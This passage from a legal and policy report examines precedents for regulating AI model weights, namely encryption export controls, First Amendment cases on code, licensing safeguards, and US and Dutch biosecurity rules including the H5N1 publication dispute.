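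Karn then submitted a disk of his own, containing code printed in the back of the book. In May the department ruled that the disk was a defence article and needed a licence. He appealed, and the State Department (1994) upheld the ruling that October. It explained that the exemption for public-domain material applied only to "technical data", which under the arms regulations did not include cryptographic software. In the same letter, it called the code on the disk strategically important enough to justify continued control. Karn lost a further appeal in 1995 and sued, one of several people to challenge the encryption rules on constitutional grounds.

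In court, the government relied on the difference in effort between using code from the disk and using code from the book. According to the State Department's *Defendants' Statement of Material Facts*, a person with the disk had to write a few instructions for input and output, convert the code with commercially available software and type a command. A reader of the book first had to scan the pages. Scanners misread characters, and finding an error in the code required knowledge of both the programming language and cryptography. The FEAL-8 cipher in early copies of the book would not have worked because of a mistake in the printed code, which the disk corrected.

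These facts support a claim that the disk was more convenient, but they do not show that the book was safe to export if the disk was dangerous. A foreign government could easily have paid a programmer to correct the scanned code, as volunteers did for PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), an email encryption program that Phil Zimmermann had released in 1991. In 1997 supporters took the source code of a new version out of the United States as printed books. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages, corrected the errors and built a working program that people outside the United States could download.

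The Commerce Department kept the distinction between print and disk in its 1996 rule. Officials saw the weakness in this distinction and reserved the right to control print that a scanner could read easily. Two years later, EFF tested the rule with *Cracking DES*, a book containing the design and software of its machine. *"Cracking DES" Shows How the Electronic Frontier Foundation's Machine Beat Government Encryption* (O'Reilly, 1998) explains that the publisher issued the book only in print because of the export controls, but designed it to be easy to scan.

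Posting code online was harder, because the site had to take precautions against foreign downloads. Under the 1996 rule, it could do this with an early form of gated download, in which it checked that each requesting computer was in the United States, warned the user about the export rules and required the user to acknowledge them.

### Publishing encryption source code today

The January 2000 rule let people post most public encryption source code without a licence or review. They only had to send the Commerce Department the web address or a copy by the time of export. They did not have to screen downloads, and posting the code where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly sending it to a prohibited country.

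*Technology and software* (2016), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) text in force that August, still made public source code subject to the EAR but allowed its export under a licence exception. Whoever published the code had to email both BIS and the NSA. In September 2016 BIS moved this requirement to section 742.15(b), whose current text puts qualifying source code outside the EAR.

Suppose that a programmer in Boston has written a messaging app and wants to post its source code on a public website. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items* gives the rule, which she can apply in this order:

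1. She checks whether the code belongs in entry 5D002, the control-list entry for encryption software. An app that keeps messages secret with a 128-bit key generally does, unless one of the entry's exclusions applies.
2. She checks whether the code will be publicly available under the ordinary test for published material. It still qualifies if companies have to pay her a fee or royalty for products they develop from it.
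3. She checks whether the app uses "non-standard cryptography". If it uses only published, standard ciphers, the code is outside the EAR once she posts it, and she does not have to tell anyone.
4. If the app does use non-standard cryptography, she emails the web address or a copy of the code to BIS and to an official called the ENC Encryption Request Coordinator. Having sent an address, she has to write again only if the code moves. Having sent a copy, she has to send a new one whenever she changes how the encryption works.

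Once the source code meets these conditions, the ready-to-run version of the app is also outside the EAR, provided it too is publicly available.

Step 3 dates from 29 March 2021. Before then, every publisher of encryption source code had to send the email, even for a small project using standard ciphers. Goodwin's *Spring Cleaning* (2021) describes the change as part of a wider reduction in paperwork, which also ended many reports on mass-market products. *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls Reporting Requirements*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that "non-standard" generally covers proprietary or unpublished methods, such as a secret cipher that no recognised standards body has adopted. The remaining duty fits the old purpose of keeping the government informed, since officials can already study standard ciphers on their own.

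Section 742.15(b) gives BIS no power to refuse and does not require the programmer to wait for a reply, so she can send the email and post the code the same afternoon.

### How far the comparison with weights goes

A rule copied from section 742.15(b) would require an AI developer to send the government a link when it published a model's weights. The rule would not restrict access to the weights. Officials would also learn little from it about a well-known model, since they could find the link themselves. Notification could still help with obscure releases, or if the developer had to attach its own test results.

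Two other encryption policies are closer precedents for officials who want to test a model before its release. Under the January 2000 rule, a company that asked for a review of a commercial product could ship it to non-government users after 30 days unless officials told it otherwise. From 1980, cryptography researchers could also voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. By 1996, according to the National Research Council, the agency had asked for only a few changes, and the scheme did not seem to have discouraged research. Making developers wait before they post weights would go further than either policy, because the 30-day rule applied to commercial products and researchers were free to ignore the NSA's scheme.

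Clinton's reason for controlling encryption software applies at least as well to weights. Programmers read source code to learn how a cipher works, so controlling the code also restricts an explanation, but a reader can learn almost nothing from a weights file. The printed-book exception would not help much with weights, because the compressed copy of GLM-5.3 would fill about 500 million pages at 1,500 bytes per page.

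Under the 1992 agreement, officials accepted a 40-bit limit only for software whose users could not lengthen the key. A developer that publishes a model just below a capability threshold cannot promise that it will stay below it, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model. A provider that keeps the weights on its own servers can come much closer to meeting the 1992 condition.

Encryption mainly protects its users' data, and the National Research Council counted the protection of information among the country's vital interests. Weak export versions therefore left honest people exposed. Criminals can use encryption to hide their activities, but a cipher does not find flaws in somebody else's network, as Model X could. Open-weight models have defensive uses too, so the difference is one of degree, but the case for free publication is still stronger for a cipher than for a model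 whose most unusual skill is attack.

A competent programmer can also write a cipher from a published description, without the original file. By December 1997, DES was in 281 foreign products, according to a count that EFF cited. US controls could do little to keep DES from foreign users by then, although they could still cost US companies sales. A description of GLM-5.3's design would not let anyone reproduce the model, because the weights come from an expensive training run.

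Controlling the first release of weights could therefore cause a longer delay than controlling a cipher. The delay would last until someone stole the weights or another developer published a comparable model. After that, the US government would be in much the same position as with DES, restricting its own developers while foreign users obtained what they needed elsewhere.

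## Whether releasing weights is protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge "the freedom of speech". A developer that needed a licence before it could post weights would probably challenge the rule with an argument like this:

1. Computer code can be speech.
2. A rule against publishing without a licence is a prior restraint.
3. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional.
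4. A licence requirement for releasing weights is therefore presumptively unconstitutional.

The first step is incomplete because weights may not be speech even if some code is. Judges have debated whether code is speech since the 1990s, most recently in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a Third Circuit appeals court ruling on files for 3D-printing guns.

### From cipher disks to DVDs

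Phil Karn, the engineer who wanted to export a textbook's ciphers on a disk, lost the earliest of the main cases. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a federal trial judge in Washington assumed that the source code was speech but still upheld the export controls. He applied a form of "intermediate scrutiny" from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a protester's conviction for burning his draft card. Under this test, the government may restrict conduct that contains some speech if it has an important reason unrelated to the message and burdens no more speech than necessary. The judge found that officials objected to what the disk could do, not to the ideas on it. In 1997, after authority over encryption exports had moved to the Commerce Department, an appeals court sent the case back without ruling on the speech question.

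According to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024), the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, publish the source code for his cipher, Snuffle, or the paper describing it. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It held that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint but gave no opinion on object code.

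The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. The Third Circuit writes that the case had become moot, whereas Rozenshtein writes that the government settled. The withdrawn opinion is not binding, although courts still cite it.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs he had written to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers exchange ideas with it. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. But the court left open whether either the old export rules or the newly relaxed ones could stand, and told the trial court to apply intermediate scrutiny.

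*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, had posted its source code and object code, and film studios sued him under a copyright law against distributing such tools. The Second Circuit, in New York, held that both forms can be speech when programmers use them to communicate with each other, but that a person's commands to a computer never are. The court upheld the order against Corley because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs. The ruling is still good law in the Second Circuit.

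All of these courts accepted or assumed that source code can be speech. But the Ninth Circuit was the only appeals court to strike down a licence requirement, and it later withdrew that opinion.

### The gun-file cases

In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take down its files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. The company sued two years later and asked for permission to publish while the case continued. The Fifth Circuit refused in 2016 without deciding whether the files were speech. It reasoned that the company's loss would be temporary if it eventually won, but that the files would stay on the internet for good once posted. A court could apply the same reasoning to weights.

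The Supreme Court declined to hear that dispute (Certpool docket page, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*). The State Department settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish, but several states persuaded a federal judge in Seattle to block the settlement. The government later moved the files to the EAR, where a special clause still controls ready-to-print versions.

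According to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), the company's fight then continued in New Jersey, where the attorney general sent it a cease-and-desist letter in July 2018. That November, the legislature made it a crime to give unlicensed people in the state any digital files that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun.

The Third Circuit unanimously upheld the dismissal of the company's suit on 12 February 2026. It agreed that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code, which has no expressive purpose or use. It rejected the comparison between code and music because a musical score has no purely functional use. The judges also reasoned that something does not become speech just because it teaches, borrowing law professor Orin Kerr's example that robbing a bank is an instructive way to teach bank robbery.

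The court said judges should consider the code's technical nature, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, the code's purpose, and what it communicates. The company lost because its complaint listed file formats and declared that every file had artistic and political value, but did not explain what the files contained or how anyone used them. The trial court had offered the company a chance to add these facts, but the company declined. The court therefore did not decide whether gun files are speech.

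Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) concludes that the decision improved technology companies' chances of protection, depending on how expressive judges find their code. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to take the case, calls the decision a break with 25 years of precedent. The petition also says that a federal court in Florida adopted the five-part inquiry within two weeks.

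The petition mainly objects to how early the Third Circuit considers what code does. The Sixth Circuit first accepted that source code was speech and considered its function only when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. Under the Third Circuit's approach, a court can reject the speech claim because of the code's function before the government has to give any reasons. The Third Circuit explicitly rejected the Sixth Circuit's reasoning, so the two courts do conflict. But a Supreme Court ruling for the company might not settle the status of weights, because the Sixth Circuit case concerned Junger's programs, which were readable source code.

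New Jersey at first waived its right to respond to the petition in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). The Supreme Court's docket shows that the justices asked for a response on 24 September and that the state filed its opposition on 25 November. By 2 December, the Court had not announced whether it would hear the case.

### Why weights are a harder case than source code

Rozenshtein argues that weights fall well outside the First Amendment. He compares a toy model's weights, a list of numbers, with the short program that builds the model. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the program, but even a skilled engineer cannot tell what the numbers mean. No person wrote the numbers either, and people mostly use them to make a computer do something.

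The Third Circuit's questions give different answers for a professor's source code and for Model X, the imaginary hacking model:

| Question | Professor's source code | Model X's weights |
|---|---|---|
| What is its technical nature? | Text that programmers can read | Billions of numbers that nobody can read directly |
| How do people use it? | They study it, change it and run it | Most run it; some researchers analyse it |
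| Who communicates with whom? | One programmer with others | Mainly a user with a machine |
| What is its purpose? | To explain a method and carry it out | Mainly to perform tasks |
| What does it communicate? | The steps of an algorithm | Little, without computer analysis |

Defenders of open weights can answer that weights carry information, since they hold what a model learned from its training data. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court remarked that creating and disseminating information is speech. The Third Circuit read that remark narrowly. It compared code to aeronautical charts, which are full of information but have been treated by courts as products, like a compass. Rozenshtein considers a comparison between weights and seismograph readings. He replies that even if the law protects scientific data, people mainly use weights to run a model, and seldom as a description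 of anything.

He calls weights instructions, which is not strictly accurate because a separate program does the arithmetic. Defense Distributed relies on the same point when it describes its gun files as "mere information stores" that "do not self-execute". This is a weak defence for Model X, because nearly everyone who downloads the weights will have a program ready to run them.

The research argument is stronger under the Third Circuit's test, which depends on actual use. Scientists who study how models work internally need the weights, and they publish what they find. A developer challenging a licence requirement would have a better case if it sued alongside such researchers and described particular discoveries in its complaint. The suit might win protection for sharing weights with researchers without establishing a right to give them to everybody.

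A company might also release weights to make a point, such as to protest AI regulation. Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment would then apply, but he expects the government to win under the draft-card test if its reason for restricting the release is important and unrelated to the protest. The company could still make its point in an essay.

An article in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to be "pure speech." Restrictions on them would then face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. But a model's ability to produce sentences doesn't make its weights a statement by anyone. *The Once and Future Fable 5*, an essay on a dispute over an Anthropic model, accepts that code is technically speech but argues that governments already regulate many other things that technically count as speech.

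### When a licence counts as a prior restraint

In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court gave building permits, which newspapers also need for their offices, as an example of a legal requirement that rarely threatens speech. It treated licences as especially suspect only when they have a close enough connection to expression. The second step of the developer's argument therefore depends on the first, because a licence for weights is a prior restraint in the constitutional sense only if releasing weights is closely connected to expression.

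Even then, the reason for the licence matters. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a limit on transmitting weights is lawful if it targets what the weights do, and notes that courts have upheld such limits even for source code. This argument suits a threshold based on hacking, because the damage happens when software attacks a machine. A threshold based on a model's power to persuade voters would be much easier to challenge, because the feared harm would come from people reading words and changing their minds.

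Lawmakers could avoid a prior restraint by making it a crime to release certain weights, as New Jersey did with gun files. The developer could then publish first and defend itself afterwards. For a company just over the threshold, this might be worse than a licence, since it would have no official approval to rely on and would risk prosecution if it had misjudged its own test results.

The presumption against prior restraints is strong but not absolute. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court suggested that the government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified the ban. In 1979 a federal judge blocked a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the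 case after a newspaper printed similar information. If weights are speech, officials would need comparably strong evidence about a particular model to block its release, and their case would weaken once a similar model was available.

Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, and foreign companies abroad have no First Amendment rights. American users might still have a claim. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it.

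### Building safeguards into a licence

The rules for a lawful licensing scheme come largely from film censorship. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors, which would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the scheme gave exhibitors too little protection against delay and error. The Court required censors to decide within a short, fixed period. To ban a film, they had to go to court and prove their case, and the court had to rule promptly.

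Later cases adjusted these requirements. Officials must apply narrow, objective standards, so they cannot refuse a permit because they dislike the speaker. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), the leading opinion kept the deadline and prompt access to a court but did not require the city to file the lawsuit, because a business that wanted a licence had enough reason to sue. Permit schemes that do not depend on content, such as those for large events in parks, need even fewer protections.

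The encryption rules in Bernstein's case failed on each count. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy interests. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. A rejected applicant could appeal within the department, which only had to answer within a reasonable time. The applicant could not challenge the final decision in court.

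Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any regime that licenses them should include First Amendment protections either way. Lawmakers could then act with less risk before the courts settle the question, and the safeguards would protect developers from slow or arbitrary officials even if weights turned out not to be speech.

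For Model X, the case law suggests a statute that names the test and the score that triggers review, and that lets officials refuse a licence only for the specified danger. Officials would have perhaps 30 days to decide, which seems feasible because CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 in less time. If they refused, they would have to ask a judge to uphold the decision, and the judge would also have a deadline.

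The hardest part to draft is what happens if the officials miss their deadline. With films, the obvious remedy is to let the exhibitor go ahead, but the same remedy for weights could let an overdue report lead to an irreversible release. Congress could let a judge grant one short extension for a stated reason, which would protect the developer better than letting the agency extend its own deadline.

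A licensing requirement could be unconstitutional even if its procedures were fair. Maryland's censors could use a fair procedure to ban obscene films because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity. If courts treated weights as fully protected speech, the government would still have to meet strict scrutiny for each refusal, however quickly it acted. Procedural safeguards would help most if courts applied intermediate scrutiny.

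### Limits on API access

When a developer offers a model only through an API and doesn't publish the weights, a limit on that service does not restrain publication of the weights. A constitutional challenge to the limit would instead concern the model's answers. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that those answers are protected by the public's right to receive information and the developer's right to editorial control.

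Salib, in the Washington University Law Review, disagrees. A chatbot can produce countless opinions that neither its developer nor its user has ever held, so he sees no protected speaker behind them. He thinks the First Amendment still applies, though less stringently, when the government regulates tools that help people speak or listen. He thinks a requirement to check the identity of customers who want Model X's hacking abilities would be fairly easy to defend. A ban on answers that criticise the president would be much harder on either view, because the government would be suppressing an opinion.

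Restricting API access to a model can burden users more than restricting downloads of its weights. Rozenshtein allows that a ban on sharing weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game. But he argues that most people use models through a company's servers and don't need the weights. That argument would be much weaker if the government also restricted API access to the same model.

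### The European approach

European judges would probably spend less time on whether weights are speech. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information, but allows restrictions that have a basis in law, serve a listed aim such as national security or preventing crime, and are necessary in a democratic society. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects scientific research and requires limits on rights to be proportionate. In *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), a case about a former spy's memoirs, the European Court of Human Rights held that the Convention allows prior restraints in principle but that they need "the most careful scrutiny". In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), after Turkey blocked a whole website-hosting service to suppress one site, the court required tight legal limits on such bans and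 effective judicial review. A government that refused to let a developer release Model X would therefore have to explain why a milder measure, such as a delay while defenders fixed their systems, was not enough.

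## Biology: agent lists, experiment categories and restricted publication

Rules on dangerous biological research mostly restrict who can hold a pathogen, who can send one abroad and which experiments can receive public funding. They set thresholds by naming organisms, by describing experiments or, for synthetic DNA, by the length of the sequence ordered. Scientists remain largely free to publish what they find. The US and Dutch governments challenged that freedom in a dispute that began in 2011 over two bird flu papers. The papers came out in full, partly because nobody could find a workable way to share the details with only some readers.

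### Lists of dangerous agents

A laboratory in the United States has to register with the government before it can hold any of 63 listed organisms and toxins. The list includes ricin, foot-and-mouth disease virus, and the organisms that cause anthrax and smallpox. Two federal agencies, one for public health and one for agriculture, run the scheme, called the Federal Select Agent Program. In 2024 it had 230 registered organisations and carried out 196 inspections. The FBI checks everyone who will work with a listed agent, and laboratories must promptly report any theft, loss or release.

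Congress ordered the first list of select agents in 1996, after a microbiologist bought three vials of plague bacteria under false pretences. The early rules mainly covered transfers between laboratories. After the anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people, Congress extended the rules to possession and use. Officials now review the list at least every two years. HHS's latest changes, in *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), took effect on 16 January 2025.

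Some entries include a test as well as a name. Newcastle disease virus, which infects poultry, counts only in its virulent forms. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins List* defines these partly by a numerical capability threshold, a score of 0.7 or more on a standard test in day-old chicks. The list also excludes weak strains of several other agents, but only if the holder can verify that its strain is one of them. A rule on AI models could similarly place the burden of proof on the developer, treating a large model as dangerous until the developer produced test results below the threshold.

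The select agent rules apply to physical material, including some DNA and RNA that could produce an infectious virus, but not to genome sequences stored on a computer. Anyone can look up the genome of the anthrax bacterium in a public database, but they must register before keeping the bacterium itself.

The Australia Group, an informal forum of 43 participants including the European Union, agrees on common export control lists for pathogens, toxins, chemicals and laboratory equipment. It first met in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. Its decisions are not binding, so each government puts them into its own export law. The United States does this through the Commerce Control List. The controls also cover technology for producing the listed items, but not information in the public domain or basic scientific research. A scientist may therefore need a licence to mail a virus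 to a colleague abroad, but not to send a published paper about it.

### From named agents to dangerous outcomes

An agent list treats every experiment on an organism alike, although some are far riskier than others. In March 2012 the US government launched a policy on "dual-use research of concern" that combined a list with categories of experiment. It required federal agencies to review the research they funded on 15 pathogens and toxins, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service. The policy covered a project if it used one of the 15 and could produce one of seven effects, such as making the agent spread more easily.

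Officials added duties for research institutions in 2014 and guidance on potential pandemic pathogens in 2017. In May 2024 the Biden administration replaced the existing policies with a single one that covered more agents and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. President Trump issued an order the day before it took effect, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains. The order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), blamed the previous administration for weak oversight of "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make an organism more harmful. It gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy.

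The replacement came almost eleven months late. *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, dates it to 28 July 2026. The policy itself, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and drops the fixed list of agents. The ban can apply to work on any microorganism or biological toxin capable of causing harm. It covers a project that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, if the project could also have significant negative consequences for society.

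If it is unclear whether a project meets this definition, it goes to an independent review body, which should normally make a recommendation within 90 days. Research institutions have until January 2027 to set up their own review committees. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

A definition based on outcomes avoids the gaps in a list but is harder to apply. The policy counts an outcome as possible if scientists with relevant expertise would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", and experts can disagree about what is trivial. Researchers also assess their own projects first and have a reason to answer no, so the review body can audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. A capability threshold for AI would need a similar check if it relied on developers' own tests.

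The ban applies only where there is federal funding. The U.S. Government strongly encourages institutions without federal funding to follow equivalent procedures, and warns that not doing so may count against them if they later apply for funds. It acknowledges that stopping all such research would require new legislation.

### The length of a DNA order

Laboratories can order custom DNA by sending a company the sequence they want. Before making it, a careful supplier checks the customer and compares the order with "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The US government began recommending these checks in 2010. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), they remained voluntary until 2023, when an order by President Biden made screening a condition of federal research funding.

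The resulting 2024 framework set the threshold in nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA. Suppliers were to screen orders of at least 200 nucleotides, and from 13 October 2026 they were to compare sequences in stretches of 50, according to the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University. Using shorter stretches makes it harder to avoid detection but can cause more false alarms, since harmless organisms share many short sequences with dangerous ones. The framework reduced false alarms by excluding sequences identical to those in unregulated organisms.

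Trump's May 2025 order called for a new framework before the screening threshold was due to change to 50 nucleotides. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, and it will apply in full from October 2027. Recipients of federal life sciences funding will then have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research organisations, explains that suppliers could previously vouch for their own compliance, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now verify their screening systems. Suppliers must also keep records for at least eight years.

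The 50-nucleotide threshold determines which orders a supplier has to examine, not how dangerous they are. The supplier then compares those orders with known sequences to identify which ones deserve concern.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that a machine must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. The control is built into equipment that the seller no longer holds. However, it applies only to new machines, and older ones remain in use.

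*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a report in the Chinese science press, collected US scientists' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary screening to verification but doubted that NIST would have enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT objected that orders below 50 nucleotides escape screening and that the rules do not cover privately funded customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from a supplier.

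NTI wants Congress to extend screening to every customer, and bills in both chambers, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could provide the basis. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that US rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American laboratories.

### Why results usually stay public

The main biological rules differ in what sets them off and in what they restrict:

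| Rules | Threshold | What they restrict | Whom they bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select agent rules | 63 named agents and toxins | Possession, use and transfer | All laboratories in the United States |
| Export laws based on Australia Group lists | Named agents, equipment and related technology | Shipment and transfer abroad | Exporters in participating countries |
| US research policy, July 2026 | Seven outcomes, plus serious consequences for society | Federal funding | Recipients of federal life sciences funding |
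| US synthesis policy, November 2026 | Orders of 50 nucleotides or more | Purchases of synthetic DNA and RNA | Recipients of federal life sciences funding |

None of the US rules in the table imposes a general duty to get permission before publishing. This stems from National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan signed in September 1985, when officials feared that the Soviet Union was profiting from open American science. The directive left the results of federally funded fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required secrecy, the government was to classify the work. Agencies could restrict how scientists carried out or reported unclassified research of this kind only where a statute allowed it.

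The directive is a presidential policy, so a later president could withdraw it, but successive administrations have kept it. The EAR's exemption for fundamental research follows the same approach. The directive forces officials to decide early whether to classify research, because classifying a result has little effect once the scientist has described it at conferences and sent it to foreign colleagues.

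The July 2026 U.S. Government policy allows for more scrutiny before publication. It includes "an information hazard" among the harms that can make research dangerous, and a project's plan for reducing risk may include telling a journal about the work before submitting the paper. If the journal asks, authors must also describe the precautions they took. But the policy only advises editors to consider a stricter review than usual, and it does not give officials a general power to stop a paper.

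### The bird flu papers

In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for people in flu research. He submitted the results to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted a related study to *Nature*. The National Institutes of Health had funded both projects.

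The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts that advises the US government, reviewed the manuscripts that autumn. It thought the research was valuable because scientists had not known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. It also feared that somebody could follow the papers to make a dangerous virus. In December the board made a non-binding request that the journals publish the main findings but leave out the details that would allow misuse.

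The plan depended on getting the missing details to people who needed them, such as scientists tracking flu outbreaks. In December officials said they would try to build a secure system for vetted readers around the world. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting discussed the idea in February 2012 and rejected it for these two papers. They saw how hard it would be to set up such a system quickly under so many national and international laws, according to The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012).

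US officials had reached a similar conclusion by late March. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, told the public radio station WUTC (2012) that the government had first led members to expect a way to share the details, then told them that legal and security obstacles ruled it out.

Export law was one obstacle to sharing the details only with selected scientists. Alice Gast, who had helped lead an expert study of export controls on science, told WRVO (2012) that researchers who agreed to limit access would lose the exemption for fundamental research. They could then need a licence to send the withheld details to a flu expert abroad. The law thus made it easier to publish the details to everyone, including a potential terrorist, than to send them to a chosen group of scientists. The EAR can likewise give developers of controlled model weights an incentive to publish them openly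 rather than restrict access.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to recommend full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The majority explained in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) that the revised papers did not appear to enable misuse in the near term. It had also seen new evidence that the findings could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and it worried that withholding them would damage international cooperation.

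The six dissenters thought Fouchier's revised paper could still enable misuse immediately. They also doubted its practical benefits, because existing surveillance was too slow to detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread. In a letter reported by CTV News, one of the dissenters, Michael Osterholm, complained that the board had merely "kicked the can down the road", because Fouchier already had further results that could cause another standoff.

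Both sides wanted the government to create a way to give vetted readers access to sensitive results. The majority expected scientists to soon produce findings too dangerous to publish widely but too useful to keep from health officials. For the two papers under review, however, the only options were to publish the details or withhold them from nearly everyone.

*Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (Collins, 2012) announced on 19 April that Collins and the health secretary accepted the board's advice. *Nature* published Kawaoka's study in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* later set out stricter options for Congress, including compulsory federal review before publication and licences for the researchers allowed to see the results, but the July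 2026 policy adopted neither of these.

### The Dutch export licence

On 7 March 2012 the Dutch health minister told parliament in a letter that Fouchier also needed an export permit to send detailed information about the virus outside the European Union (CIDRAP, *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*, 2012). Dutch officials saw the permit requirement as their only legal instrument. Fouchier at first refused to apply. He called the demand censorship and said his group would never seek an export permit for a scientific manuscript (CIDRAP, *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*).

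He complied under protest. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), he could otherwise have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. The government granted the licence in April 2012, and Erasmus then challenged the requirement in court.

The dispute was over whether the work was fundamental research, which EU export rules exempt. Fouchier argued that it was. Koos van der Bruggen, who had worked on biosecurity for the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, thought Fouchier's position was inconsistent because Fouchier had also presented the research as a way to prevent bird flu or develop vaccines. Van der Bruggen doubted that much purely fundamental research still exists in the life sciences, since scientists now plan for applications from the start. An AI company would face the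 same difficulty if it described its model as both a scientific result and a product.

On 20 September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled that the government had been right to demand a licence. The appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in 2015. Slides published by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office, give the date as 22 June, while Arms Control Law gives it as 15 July. The judges reasoned that Erasmus had already received its licence and so had nothing to appeal against. They did not decide whether the government could require one.

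The government considered its approach vindicated, and van der Bruggen reported that those involved commonly believed Dutch researchers still had to apply for export licenses. Anyone who objected would have to sue either before applying or after being refused. Few scientists would sue, because a lawsuit could delay a paper for years. The academy had recommended an independent commission to advise researchers on such cases, but the government rejected this in October 2014 and left the job to its own export control and biosecurity offices.

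### The horsepox paper

A later experiment was published with much less government involvement. In January 2018, Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans described in *PLOS ONE* how they had built the horsepox virus from DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. Horsepox is believed to be extinct in nature and is not known to threaten people, but it is related to smallpox. The researchers wanted to develop a vaccine. Critics feared that the paper would make it easier to recreate smallpox, which the World Health Organization had declared eradicated in 1980.

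*PLOS ONE*'s dual-use research committee decided that the benefits of publishing the horsepox experiment outweighed the risks. The US dual-use policies did not apply to the experiment. Horsepox was not among the 15 listed agents, and the work was done at the University of Alberta in Canada with funding from Tonix, an American drug company.

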